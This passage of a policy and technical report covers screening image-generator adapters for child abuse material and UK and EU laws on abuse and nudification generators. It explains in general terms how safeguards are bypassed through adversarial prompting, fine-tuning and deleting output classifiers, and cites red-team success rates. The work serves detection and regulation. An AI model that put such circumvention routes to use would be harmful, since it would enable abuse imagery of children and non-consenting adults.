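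The singular value decomposition, a standard method in linear algebra, recovers the direction of w. For example, with w = (3, 4), a = (1, 2) and γ = 1, the matrix has rows (3, 6) and (4, 8). Its columns, (3, 4) and (6, 8), point in the same direction. Scaled to length one, that direction is (0.6, 0.8), the matrix's leading left singular vector, u₁. Real adapters are messier, but u₁ still gives the direction of the strongest change. The software calculates u₁ for many layers, joins the results into one long list and passes it to a simple classifier. An ordinary processor can do all this, and because there is no denoising, the process never produces a partial image.

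The team tested the method only on harmless stand-ins. It trained adapters on synthetic faces of children, youths and adults, and others on subjects such as birds, textures and scenery. It also ran its own version of Gaussian probing on the same adapters. These are the AUROC scores on the smallest of the base models:

| What the classifier had to identify | Weights (u₁) | Gaussian probing |
|---|---|---|
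| Apparent age group | 0.993 | 0.967 |
| Genus of animal | 0.987 | 0.860 |
| Which of seven kinds of subject | 0.976 | 0.986 |

Combining the two methods raised the last score to between 0.993 and 0.995, so each seems to detect something the other misses. The comparison may be slightly unfair to Gaussian probing, because Africa and colleagues recorded activity at one place in the network, whereas Suriyakumar and colleagues got their best results by combining several layers.

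The AI Security Institute's team also checked whether u₁ reflects the subject of the pictures or just their source. They trained a detector on birds from one collection and tested it on birds from another. It scored 0.77 or 0.85, depending on which collection was used for training, compared with 0.957 when the training data included both. The method detects birds in general, but some of its apparent accuracy comes from recognising the source.

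Screening for CSAM requires detecting age, but an age detector alone would be a poor screen. It would probably flag an adapter that a parent made from ordinary family photographs, because the subject is a child. A platform would also need to know whether the training images were sexual. Africa and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't guarantee success on adapters that combine child subjects with sexual images. Mai and colleagues suggest that stand-in material might mislead researchers because the model may represent the real material differently, and because offenders may adapt models in ways that researchers haven't reproduced. They propose that organisations with legal authority repeat such experiments on real material.

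However, stand-ins have a large practical advantage. Training the classifier for Gaussian probing requires access to CSAM adapters for every base model, and very few people can have that access. Any laboratory can train harmless adapters on synthetic faces, so it could prepare a detector soon after a new base model is released. An authorised organisation could then check the detector on real cases.

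### What can be learned about the private images

Gaussian probing gives a probable category for the training material, such as CSAM or adult pornography. The weight-reading method gives the probable main subject, chosen from a list of subjects its classifier was trained on. Neither method reconstructs the private images or shows how many the uploader used or who is in them.

Qiu and colleagues tried to remove the need for a list with SCOPE, a method that searches for a prompt that reveals an adapter's main subject. The first stage uses the adapter's weights to estimate how strongly each candidate prompt would activate it, without generating pictures. The second stage generates pictures from a shortlist of prompts, with and without the adapter, and looks for prompts whose pictures are consistent with one another when the adapter is used and clearly different when it isn't. This could help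 a platform find an undisclosed celebrity or a copyrighted character. For suspected CSAM, the second stage would face the legal barrier that Gaussian probing was designed to avoid.

Investigators sometimes want to know whether a particular abuse image was in a model's training set. Membership inference techniques try to determine this by comparing how the model responds to that image and to others. Mai and colleagues report that these techniques work better on small adapters that have fitted their training images too closely, as many abusive adapters have. But they don't consistently reach the very low false-positive rates that a court would need, and the investigator must already have the image. Attempts to extract training images directly have recovered few. One study that Mai and colleagues cite tested 350,000 of the most frequently duplicated images in a general-purpose model's training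 data and found 109 near-copies (about 0.03%).

Identifying a particular victim is harder than identifying a category of content, because an adapter that depicts a named woman may be meant for ordinary portraits, and one that produces pornography may not depict a real person. To identify an adapter made for intimate images of a particular woman, a platform has to show that the training combined her likeness with sexual imagery. Mai and colleagues describe this as an open problem. They suggest comparing a reference photograph with the adapter's weights, which would at least let a victim make a complaint without the platform generating any images.

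### False alarms on a large platform

Harmful adapters are probably a small minority of uploads, so even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 adapters, of which 100 are harmful, and its screen detects every harmful one but wrongly flags 1% of the others:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 0 | 100 |
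| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,099 | 98,901 | 100,000 |

Only 100 of the 1,099 flagged adapters are harmful, so the precision (the share of flags that are correct) is 9%. Suriyakumar and colleagues found a 4.2% false-positive rate on the largest base model. At that rate, there would be about 4,200 false alarms and the precision would fall to about 2%. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1%. A test on 1,000 harmless adapters is too small to confirm such a rate, because it would produce only one false alarm on average.

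The figure of 100 harmful uploads is hypothetical, and the screen's precision depends heavily on it. If 1,000 of the 100,000 adapters were harmful, precision would be 50%. The total of 100,000 is realistic, since Suriyakumar and colleagues cite a report that users of one site trained hundreds of thousands of adapters in one month.

Encouragingly, when Africa and colleagues applied their age detector to 627 adapters of unrelated subjects, such as scenery and textures, it gave none of them a confident age label. But that result is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.5%, which would mean nearly 500 false alarms in 100,000 uploads. Adapters trained on lawful pictures of children would add to these.

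False alarms are also unusually hard to resolve. A trained reviewer can look at a picture flagged by an image classifier like OpenAI's, but can't lawfully generate CSAM to check whether an adapter was flagged correctly. The platform can examine the adapter's description, the sample pictures and the uploader's other files, or refer the case to the authorities. With a precision of 9%, automatically reporting every flagged uploader to the police would put about ten innocent people under suspicion for each guilty one, assuming one upload per person. Delaying publication while someone looks for other evidence would be more reasonable. The screen would still have cleared almost 99,000 out of 100,000 uploads.

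As with OpenAI's prompt and image checks, a second test helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the platform runs the 1,099 flagged adapters through a second screen that also detects every harmful one and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If the two screens' errors are unrelated, only about 10 false alarms remain, and the precision rises from 9% to 91%. Real methods will share some errors, for example on adapters that depict adults who look young. They will also miss some harmful adapters, and if the platform acts only on adapters that both screens flag, a miss by either one lets the adapter through.

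Budd, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models*, propose a framework that combines evidence from four layers: analysis of the model's embeddings (its numerical representations of concepts), classification of the path it follows while denoising, inspection of its weights, and a neural network that encodes the model in a form that software can compare. They leave controlled experiments to future work, so the framework has no detection or false-alarm rate yet. The gain Africa and colleagues got by combining weights with internal activity suggests the approach is sound, although they measured it on harmless subjects.

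### Models outside the reach of a screen

Suriyakumar and colleagues set out to detect only whether someone trained an adapter directly on material from a harmful category. A model can become able to produce CSAM in other ways. Creţu's experiments showed that a generator can combine subjects it learned from separate, lawful pictures. A user can also combine several adapters or merge models. Mai and colleagues describe a seized computer containing several components, none of which is an abuse generator by itself, so a screen that examines each file separately could correctly clear them all.

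ESGI's brief of the same title, which set out the problem for Budd and colleagues, warns that many models can produce inappropriate material with the right prompt although nobody trained them for it. Evidence about what a model was trained on therefore doesn't establish what it can produce. A negative result from Gaussian probing means that the adapter doesn't look like those trained on CSAM, but the base model may still be unsafe. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave the testing of base models to later research.

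It is also uncertain how well the methods would hold up against people who try to defeat them. Africa and colleagues withheld some of the weaknesses they found, and Suriyakumar and colleagues ask other researchers to report new ones privately so that users of the system can fix them before publication. This is sensible because some organisations may already be deploying the method with Thorn, but outsiders can't fully check the method's reliability as a result.

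Platforms cannot screen an adapter that its maker never uploads, and offenders can train one at home and keep it or share it privately. The methods could still help if police later seize the computer. Reading the weights would be particularly practical in that case because it needs neither a description of the file nor specialised hardware. By then, however, the owner may already have used the adapter to make images.

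## The United Kingdom's offences for generators made or adapted for abuse

Someone in England who has an abuse generator but no abuse images may not have broken the law. Creating, possessing or sharing CSAM is a crime in the UK even if the images are AI-generated, but those offences cover the images, not the software that makes them. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), a minister told the House of Lords that fine-tuned models which help people create CSAM were still legal and that the government intended to ban them. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* contains this ban, though ministers may not yet have brought it into force.

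The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes offenders who take an off-the-shelf model, train it on large amounts of abuse imagery or on pictures of one child, and sometimes sell the result at a large profit. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes CSAM, came across an anonymous web page with links to models depicting 128 named victims.

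### Whether section 72 is in force

According to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a briefing for police forces by the law firm DWF, the Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, and only some of its provisions took effect on 29 June. Section 72 was not one of them. Under section 255 of the Act, most provisions start on a date that a minister sets by regulations. In late August, the official text of Part 5 still labelled section 72 and the matching offences for Scotland and Northern Ireland "prospective". The Act's official contents page, updated to 6 November, doesn't make clear whether a minister has since set a date.

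Prosecutors can't use the possession offence until it comes into force. After that, anyone who still has a generator made or adapted for abuse would be committing the offence, even if they made the generator years earlier.

### What the offence covers

Section 72 adds a new section 46A to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. The new section criminalises making or adapting a thing "for use for creating" CSA images, or for use in facilitating their creation. It also criminalises possessing, supplying or offering to supply a thing made or adapted for that use, which the Act calls a "CSA image-generator". A "thing" includes a program, a service and information in electronic form. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, and a sentence of 12 months or more also puts the offender on the sex offenders register. Company directors are personally liable if they consented to or connived at the offence.

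"CSA images" include indecent photographs of children and pictures that look like such photographs. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland they also include "prohibited images", a category meant for drawings and other pictures that don't look photographic. The Scottish definition leaves these out, so a model adapted to draw abuse as cartoons could be illegal in the rest of the UK but not in Scotland.

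Parliament didn't specify what a maker must intend. The words "for use for" suggest a purpose, which could be the maker's own or the use for which the finished thing is obviously suited. English courts normally presume that a serious offence requires a guilty mind unless Parliament has ruled this out, which favours the first reading.

Under the Act, a person charged with possessing or supplying a CSA image-generator has a defence if they prove that they didn't know, and had no cause to suspect, that it was one. Someone who downloaded a misleadingly labelled adapter could use this defence, but it would probably fail if the sample pictures beside the download link made the purpose obvious. The defence isn't available to a person charged with making or adapting the generator.

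People who received a generator they hadn't asked for also have a defence if they didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. Further defences protect the intelligence agencies, the communications regulator Ofcom, and anyone acting to prevent, detect or investigate crime. The Act has no general defence for legitimate reasons, so an academic who collected abusive adapters to study them would have to argue that the work served to prevent crime, or get official authorisation.

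Sites that store files for users commit no offence by storing a generator they didn't know about, provided they remove it promptly once they do know. A flag from a screening method with 9% precision is hardly knowledge, though it is certainly cause for suspicion. A site that left a flagged adapter online could probably still claim protection for storing it, but it is less clear whether the protection covers offering the file for download. The rule also gives sites little reason to look for abusive adapters, since a site that never screens its files is less likely to learn about one.

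### Base models and adapters

English law has long used the phrase "made or adapted" for weapons. Under the Prevention of Crime Act 1953, an offensive weapon is an article made or adapted for causing injury, or one that the person carrying it intends to use that way. A knuckleduster is made for causing injury, a deliberately broken bottle is adapted for it, and a kitchen knife counts only if the person carrying it intends to hurt someone with it. Section 46A has no equivalent intention test, so a general-purpose generator doesn't become a CSA image-generator just because its owner plans to misuse it.

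This is the main protection for developers of base models. A court would apply the Act, which contains no separate exemption for them. The government's factsheet says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" because it targets offenders who optimise models specifically for abuse, but the offence also covers models made from scratch, so a developer who built one for abuse would be guilty. The factsheet is probably right about ordinary developers, since they make their models for other purposes.

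It is less clear whether a developer commits an offence if it knows that many people use its model for CSAM and releases the next version unchanged, because knowing about misuse is different from making a model for that purpose. A jury might infer the purpose from other evidence, such as the developer advertising the model to offenders. But a lack of safeguards wouldn't be enough, since section 46A doesn't require developers to install any.

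Adapters trained for abuse fit the offence much more easily. An adapter can't produce a picture without a base model, but it can facilitate the picture's creation, and the file is clearly information in electronic form. A person who merges the adapter into a base model has adapted that model. Subtracting the adapter later would restore the original, lawful weights but wouldn't undo the offence of having adapted them.

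Because the British offence depends on purpose, it can also cover a model that someone personalised for abuse with lawful photographs of a child. But purpose can be hard to prove, because an adapter a parent made for family portraits may look the same as one an offender made from the same photographs. To tell them apart, prosecutors would need evidence from outside the file, such as messages, saved prompts or generated pictures.

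Mai and colleagues describe a computer that holds several components, each harmless alone. A prosecutor could argue that the owner made a new "thing" by assembling them. A court would have to decide whether a folder of lawful parts is enough, or whether the owner must have connected them.

Purpose also matters when someone removes a safeguard. A person who deletes the output classifier from a downloaded generator to make CSAM has arguably adapted it for that use, but a person who deletes it because it keeps blocking medical drawings has not. A hobbyist also hasn't adapted a model for CSAM by fine-tuning it on cartoons and unknowingly restoring its ability to draw nudity, as happened in the experiments by Kim and colleagues.

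### Prompts and workflows

A person who gets CSAM from an unaltered model by adversarial prompting already commits an offence once the image exists. The Youth Justice Legal Centre's guide *AI-generated child sexual abuse material* explains that it makes no difference whether someone generated the image from scratch or altered an existing one. Section 46A adds little in this case because the model is still general-purpose. If the safeguards hold and no image results, prosecutors might still be able to charge an attempt to make one.

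It is less clear whether the definition covers saved prompts. Read literally, it seems to, because a prompt in a text file is information in electronic form and a person could write it purely to facilitate the creation of CSAM. However, few people would call a sentence an "image-generator", and courts sometimes consider the ordinary meaning of a defined term when they interpret its definition.

Section 75 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* gives another reason for doubt. It widens an existing offence of possessing a "paedophile manual" to cover advice or guidance about creating CSA images. A collection of prompts annotated for other people would fit this offence more naturally. Much of the change would have been unnecessary if the generator offence already covered every useful piece of text. This argument isn't decisive, because criminal offences often overlap. The choice of charge could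 still matter to the defendant. The Scottish version of the guidance offence has a maximum sentence of three years, compared with five for a generator, and allows a defence of legitimate reason. Section 75 was also not yet in force in August.

A saved workflow is a stronger candidate for the generator offence. This is a file that tells image software which models and adapters to load and how to combine them, so it works much like a program. The word "service" may cover more than this. If a website's operator connected it to an unaltered model and added hidden instructions that steer every request towards abuse, the operator would have made or adapted a service without changing any weights. No court has decided any of these cases.

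### Fake intimate images of adults

The government tabled the equivalent offence for images of adults late in the bill's passage, on 23 February 2026, according to a memorandum by the Home Office and Ministry of Justice (2026). This was about six weeks after X restricted Grok's public account. The offence took effect on 29 June, still before the CSAM offence. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* inserts it into the Sexual Offences Act 2003 as section 66I, which prohibits making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a thing for use as a "generator of purported intimate images".

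Under the definition quoted by the law firm Mills & Reeve, a purported intimate image appears to be a photograph or film of a person but is wholly or partly something else. The person must appear to be an adult in an intimate state. The definition therefore covers a real face on a generated body but not an obvious cartoon.

| | CSA image-generators (section 46A) | Purported intimate image generators (section 66I) |
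|---|---|---|
| Making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply | Offence | Offence |
| Possession alone | Offence | No offence under this section |
| Test of purpose | Not spelled out | What a reasonable person would think, given all the circumstances |
| Defence of not knowing | For possession and supply | None |
| Defence based on safeguards | None | The accused took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use |
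| Maximum sentence | Five years | Three years |
| In force | Not by late August 2026 | Since 29 June 2026 |

Consent matters under section 66I only in the defence of reasonable steps, so the prosecution doesn't have to show that anybody used the tool on an unwilling person. A company that helps adult performers make synthetic pictures of themselves could therefore fall within the offence, and would have to prove that it did everything reasonable to stop customers from uploading someone else's photograph. Parliament has in effect left providers to deal with the fact that an image doesn't show whether the person in it consented.

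People who use these tools face separate offences. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*, it became a crime on 6 February 2026 to create a purported intimate image of an adult without consent, or to request one. The second offence, *Requesting the creation of purported intimate image of adult*, doesn't require that an image exist. If a court accepts that a person can make a request to software, someone could be guilty for typing a prompt that a hosted model refuses.

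### General-purpose image editors

*Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), the guidance the Home Office gave police forces on 15 October, describes the new offences as covering "nudification tools". The law firm Kingsley Napley reads section 99 as aimed at companies that provide software designed to strip clothes from pictures. Section 66I covers these obvious cases but isn't limited to them. The guidance is non-statutory, so it can help police decide what to investigate but can't change the offence's scope.

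For a general-purpose image editor, the result depends on what a reasonable person would make of "all the circumstances". An app's name and advertising are clearly relevant. If the app has no sexual branding and its author doesn't know that people use it to undress women, a reasonable person would probably say that the author supplied it for editing pictures. The answer could change once the author learns how people use it. When AI Forensics set up image-editing apps with neutral branding, 73% of the requests were sexual. An author who saw similar requests in the app's logs and did nothing would find it harder to argue that the app was just an image editor.

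Even then, taking all reasonable steps remains a defence. A court might expect less of a hobbyist than of a large company that hosts a model. It could reasonably expect the company to check requests and finished images, since OpenAI's tests suggest that such checks catch most violating images.

A developer of open-weight models has fewer options after release, but beforehand it can filter the training data, remove the model's ability to generate nudity and test whether fine-tuning restores it. Users can get around these safeguards, but the developer may still have a defence, because the defence concerns the steps it took, not whether they worked. A prosecutor could argue that a developer who knew how easily users could undo the safeguards should have kept the weights private. The Act doesn't settle this question, and the European Union's ban raises a similar one about what counts as a reasonable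 safeguard.

### Criticism from support organisations

Campaigners have mostly welcomed the new offences but doubt they will be enough. The domestic abuse charity Refuge, in *Intimate Image Abuse Research Reveals Rising Reports but Low Charge Rates*, argues that "legislative change alone is not sufficient", because many of the women it supports get an inadequate response from the police. The October guidance might help, but to enforce an offence aimed at toolmakers, investigators must also identify a developer or supplier, who may be abroad. Section 66I applies to British nationals and companies that act overseas, but not to a foreign company that operates entirely outside the country.

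The offences are also limited by the definition of an intimate image. On 2 December 2026 the Ministry of Justice opened an eight-week call for evidence on gaps in the law (*Call for evidence launched into online image abuse*, 2026). It covers degrading pictures that "do not necessarily need to be intimate in nature", including AI-altered images posted with abusive comments. A fake picture of a woman without her headscarf might qualify. In the same announcement, Janaya Walker of the End Violence Against Women Coalition asks the government to consider civil remedies for victims and stronger regulation of online platforms, as well as criminal law.

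### Permission to test

The defence in section 72 of acting to prevent crime doesn't allow a developer to test a model by generating CSAM. It applies only to charges involving generators, not to charges over the images the test produces. A developer would also have to prove the defence in court after a prosecution had begun, so it gives little assurance to a company planning a test.

The government announced in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) that ministers would gain the power to designate organisations, including AI developers and charities such as the IWF, as authorised testers. These testers could also check a model's protections against extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. According to the factsheet, a minister can permit relevant organisations to possess CSA image-generators for an appropriate purpose, so a tester could examine a model that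 offenders have already adapted.

The practical conditions matter because thorough testing takes many attempts. To be 95% confident that fewer than one prompt in a thousand succeeds, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts with no successes. If a model failed on a fifth of those prompts, completing the test would produce 600 illegal images. The government said it would bring together experts in AI and child safety to help design rules for protecting the data, preventing leaks and looking after the researchers who see the material.

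The announcement justified the change partly with IWF figures showing that reports of AI-generated CSAM had more than doubled, from 199 in the first ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same period of 2025. Each report is a web page, which can contain any number of images. The number of AI-generated images and videos the IWF found fell between those periods, from 6,459 to 5,560, but the number in the most severe legal category rose from 2,621 to 3,086. The case for testing holds whatever the trend, because without permission developers can test only harmless stand-ins.

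As the government describes it, the power allows testing but doesn't require it. Developers could decline to apply, and those most willing to be tested may well have the best safeguards. Ministers could also leave independent academics out of their designations, though academics have done much of the published work on how safeguards fail. According to Mai and colleagues, the scheme was still not operating in November 2026, a year after the government announced it.

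## The European Union's ban on systems without reasonable safeguards

In the European Union, a developer who releases a model with no safeguards may now be breaking the law, whereas the British offence for CSAM generators covers them only if they made or adapted the model for abuse. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, by adding two bans to Article 5's prohibited practices. Point (ba) concerns intimate images of people who haven't agreed to them, and point (bb) concerns CSAM. Both began to apply on 2 December 2026.

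Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament (MEP) who helped steer the amendment, told Euronews (2026) that people had perceived "a lacuna in the law" on deepfakes. EU law had previously dealt with them indirectly, as violations of privacy and transparency. Regulators could also use the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms and search engines. The act helped with Grok because Grok was part of a social network. It doesn't help with a nudification app that operates outside these services, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain*.

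### What counts as prohibited material

Point (ba) applies to systems that generate or manipulate "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities. The material is lawful if the person consents, but the consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". Point (bb) uses the definition of CSAM in a 2011 directive, which covers wholly synthetic material even if the child depicted does not exist.

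The ban on intimate images covers only realistic pictures that show sexually explicit activity or intimate parts. Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law, lists these parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. The ban therefore excludes cartoonish bodies, and it would also exclude many of the bikini pictures that Grok posted in January and a fake portrait of a woman without her headscarf.

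Article 5 also exempts edits that expose no more of a person than the original did, such as brightening a nude photograph. The exemption applies only to point (ba), so it does not cover a system that alters CSAM.

### Three ways to break the rules

A new paragraph, 1a, restricts both points to three situations, so neither bans every system that can produce such images. Two of the situations concern the provider, who develops a system and supplies it under their own name, and one concerns the deployer, who uses it.

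| Who | Conduct | When Article 5 prohibits it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Offering a system made for the purpose | Producing such material is "the intended purpose of the AI system" |
| Provider | Offering a system without adequate safeguards | Such material is a foreseeable, reproducible result, and reasonable and adequate measures are missing |
| Deployer | Using any system | The deployer uses it "for the purpose of generating or manipulating such material" |

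An app that advertises undressing people clearly has a prohibited purpose. A company can still make intimate images of consenting adults, but according to recital 12 it needs a reliable way to obtain and later prove the consent of the person depicted. A tick-box where the uploader promises that everyone agreed would hardly be enough, because the uploader may not be the person in the photograph.

The ban on use applies only to deployers. Article 3 of the Act, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces, excludes people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity from that term. A photo studio that made fake nudes for customers would be a deployer, but a teenager who made one from a classmate's picture at home would not, so national criminal law has to deal with the teenager. The ban also excludes deployers who generate prohibited material by accident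 or use a badly safeguarded system for something lawful.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. As Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, the limit is the higher amount for large companies and the lower amount for small and medium-sized enterprises. A large company with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €140 million. For a small firm with a turnover of €2 million, the limit is €140,000, which might be less than a successful nudification app earns in a few months. Authorities can also order a system off the market, which is probably the greater threat to such a firm.

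### How the ban reaches general-purpose generators

The rule on missing safeguards applies, whatever the provider intended, if the system's design, training, capabilities or functions make prohibited material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification". The provider then needs measures that reliably prevent that outcome and measures "to correct observed or reported misuse". A provider that blocks nearly every attempt but ignores reports of a successful one could still be in breach.

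An image editor sold for touching up holiday photos falls under the ban if it can also undress people in images and has no safeguard against doing so. The clearest candidates are apps built on models like those in AI Forensics' audit, which undressed a person in response to a plain request.

Text-to-image generators are harder to classify. Point (ba) requires the picture to show an identifiable person, so the ability to draw nudity isn't enough. A generator may be able to depict celebrities but not a private person until someone personalises it, whereas an editor that accepts an uploaded photograph can depict anyone. Point (bb) doesn't require an identifiable person, so it could cover any generator that can combine children with sexual content.

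The regulation puts no number on "reproducible". When OpenAI tested GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst with hostile prompts aimed at sexual content, 0.52% of them got a violating picture through. If every attempt had that chance of success, a user would need 575 attempts to be 95% sure of one violating picture, and most people would not call that reproducible. But the same average could come from about five prompts in a thousand that work every time, in which case anyone who learned the wording could reproduce the result at will. To tell these cases apart, a regulator would have to see how often the successful prompts succeed again. (OpenAI's figure also covers sexual content of every kind, so it isn't a rate of breaches of the EU ban.)

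### Prompting as foreseeable misuse

A provider must take "reasonably foreseeable misuse" into account when it chooses its safeguards. Recital 12 also covers foreseeable circumvention that needs no significant technical modification. Adversarial prompting fits this description, since the user changes only the words of the request. A provider can't excuse a failure by saying that the user tricked the model if it should have expected that kind of trick. It has a better excuse if nobody could have foreseen the trick, but only until it notices the problem or somebody reports it, after which it must correct the problem.

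Recital 12 also contains a list of possible measures:

- cleaning the training data
- training the model to refuse
- checking prompts while the system runs
- classifying and filtering what comes out
- restricting use and detecting abuse
- giving people a way to report material and acting on the reports.

Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited material, so adopting those on the list is not enough by itself. "Sufficiently reduce" is a weaker standard than that of Article 5 itself, which requires measures that "reliably prevent" such material. The filter that Creţu and colleagues tested, for example, greatly reduced the success rate of prompts but fell far short of reliable prevention. Courts use recitals to interpret an article but can't use them to override it, so a provider would be unwise to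 depend on the recital's weaker phrase.

The reference to the state of the art also means the standard should rise over time. A provider whose hosted service relies on data filtering alone will struggle to argue that it has kept up with layered checks like OpenAI's.

Showing that a measure works "demonstrably" requires testing, and testing safeguards against CSAM is usually a crime. Point (bb) makes an exception where national law recognises a "without right" defence, under which a person with a legitimate reason to handle such material isn't acting unlawfully. Recital 13 gives red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses, as an example of what such a defence can cover. The EU regulation doesn't create the defence, so a developer in a country that has one might be able to test its safeguards directly, while a developer in a country without one has to use harmless substitutes.

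### Correcting a failure after release

The duty to correct misuse suits hosted models. According to recital 12, a provider that keeps effective control of its system, such as through a web interface, could be expected to follow up cases of misuse and report them, within the limits of privacy law. X took more than a week to first restrict Grok. A regulator could now ask whether a provider that waited so long had adequate means of correction, at least for images that fall within the definition.

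The regulation gives no deadline. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) make the related complaint that neither the amendment nor the Digital Services Act sets a deadline for platforms to remove pictures already online, while new American and British rules require removal within 48 hours.

For open-weight models, corrective measures only have to be reasonable given how the developer released the system, and the legislators mention open-source releases as an example. A developer can publish a safer version, withdraw the old one from its own page and ask other sites to do the same, but it can't change copies that people have already downloaded. The law therefore requires the least correction from these developers, even though their mistakes last longest. It could hardly require more, so the safeguards that a developer builds in before release become much more important.

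### A system and the model inside it

Article 5's ban applies to AI systems, and a model is not automatically a system. The Act's scope, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists AI systems and general-purpose AI models separately. Under Recital 97 of the original Act, a model becomes a system once someone adds further components, such as a user interface. For example, a file of weights is a model, and it becomes a system when someone builds a website that loads it, takes a prompt and returns a picture.

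The distinction hardly matters for a company that runs its own model in its own service. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* cites another sentence in recital 97, under which a company that markets a system containing its own model counts as having put the model on the market too, so it has the duties that go with both.

A developer who publishes only a file of weights doesn't have a very strong argument that Article 5 doesn't apply. Releases often include the code needed to run the model, which makes them look like systems, and legislators would have had little reason to mention open-source releases in recital 12 if they thought the ban could never apply to them. The Act's general exemption for free and open-source systems also doesn't cover systems that fall under Article 5.

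LoRA adapters fall outside the ban more easily, because an adapter is not even a complete model. The Act also treats something as "placed on the market" only if it is supplied in the course of a commercial activity, which may exclude an adapter that a hobbyist uploads for free. The British offence covers adapters more readily because it applies to any "thing" made or adapted for abuse. In the EU, an adapter made from a private image database might become subject to Article 5 only when someone connects it to a base model and offers the result as an app.

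### Who answers for a fine-tuned model

The AI Act has rules for deciding when someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes over its developer's duties, but they were written for other duties, such as technical documentation. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes the Commission's 2025 guidelines, under which a person who modifies a model becomes a provider only after a "significant change" in its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission generally presumes such a change if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

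Fine-tuning an image generator uses far less compute than this threshold. If training the original model took 99,000 processor-hours, the threshold would be 33,000, and training an adapter for one processor-hour would use 0.003% of that. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold.

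This doesn't let the person who fine-tunes the model escape Article 5. Someone can be the provider of a prohibited system without being the provider of a new model, because putting a slightly altered model into an app and offering it under one's own name is enough. A different part of the Act, Article 25, says when responsibility for a system passes from its first provider to a later one, but it deals with "high-risk" systems such as those used in hiring. For the new bans, responsibility has to be worked out from the wording of Article 5:

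| What a third party does with an open-weight model | The third party | The original developer |
|---|---|---|
| Adapts it for nudification and sells an app | Provider of a system with a prohibited purpose | Not responsible if the release had adequate safeguards |
| Deletes the output classifier and offers a general image editor | Provider of a system without adequate safeguards | Possibly responsible, if deletion was foreseeable and easy |
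| Fine-tunes it on harmless pictures, restores nudity by accident and offers an app | Responsible if the app lacks adequate safeguards, even though the change was unintended | Depends on whether this was a "significant technical modification" |
| Fine-tunes it at home and shares nothing | Outside the ban, though often not outside criminal law | The same question arises |

Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident, as it did when Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a model on Pokémon pictures. A company whose app draws cartoons could therefore breach the ban without having trained its model on any nude images, so it needs to test the model again after fine-tuning.

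How the ban applies to the original developer depends almost entirely on what "significant technical modification" means. If the test is effort, fine-tuning may not qualify, because it can take less than an hour. It also does not qualify if the test is the number of weights involved, because adapters are so small. But fine-tuning can have a very large effect, as it did when it taught a generator to draw the cartoon character Sprigatito.

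If a court decided that fine-tuning is not significant, developers of open-weight generators would need safeguards that survive it, which no published method reliably provides. The ban would in effect prohibit them from releasing capable image generators in the EU. The legislators probably didn't intend this, because they wrote in recital 12 that the prohibition should not prevent providers from "developing the technical capabilities" to generate images. A court is therefore more likely to treat fine-tuning as significant, at least when someone does it to make a model generate what it was built not to generate.

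Deleting a separate output classifier, by contrast, requires no training and leaves the weights unchanged, so a developer whose only safeguard is a removable classifier is in a weak position. Adding an adapter that someone else has already trained falls between the two, because the model's behaviour may change completely even though the user has done little more than load a second file.

### AlgorithmWatch's case for liability that follows the safeguards

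In April 2026, while the Parliament and the Council were still negotiating, two policy specialists at the human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch argued in *Addition to the AI Act* that it would be unfair to punish a provider for every conceivable use of its product (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026). They wrote that no developer can guarantee that its safeguards won't be circumvented, since users constantly discuss new ways round them. They concluded that the law should ban only systems that let people create sexual deepfakes and lack reasonable safeguards, and should spare those whose safeguards people can bypass only "with considerable effort".

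For the same reason, they want to protect the developers of base models. They want liability to fall on a third party that builds an application on someone else's model and removes the safeguards, and they want Article 5 to apply to the new system instead of the original. They worry that a broader rule would harm open-source development.

Much of the final regulation is close to what they asked for, including the definition of consent, the focus on missing safeguards and the duty to correct misuse. Two of their demands went further than the regulation. They wanted a clear statement of who is liable when someone removes a safeguard, which the regulation only implies through its phrase about technical modification. They also wanted image-editing apps to obtain consent for any picture of a real person, with exceptions for art and satire. The regulation requires only systems intended for intimate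 material to have a means of collecting consent.

The test of considerable effort that Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann propose works well for hosted models, where getting past the checks may take hundreds of attempts and cause the user to lose an account. Most safeguards on open-weight image generators would fail the test, because an hour of fine-tuning can remove them, and that isn't considerable effort. The proposal could therefore expose the developers they want to protect. They can avoid this by holding that whoever removes a safeguard is always responsible, however easy it was to remove, but developers would then have little reason to make their safeguards hard to remove.

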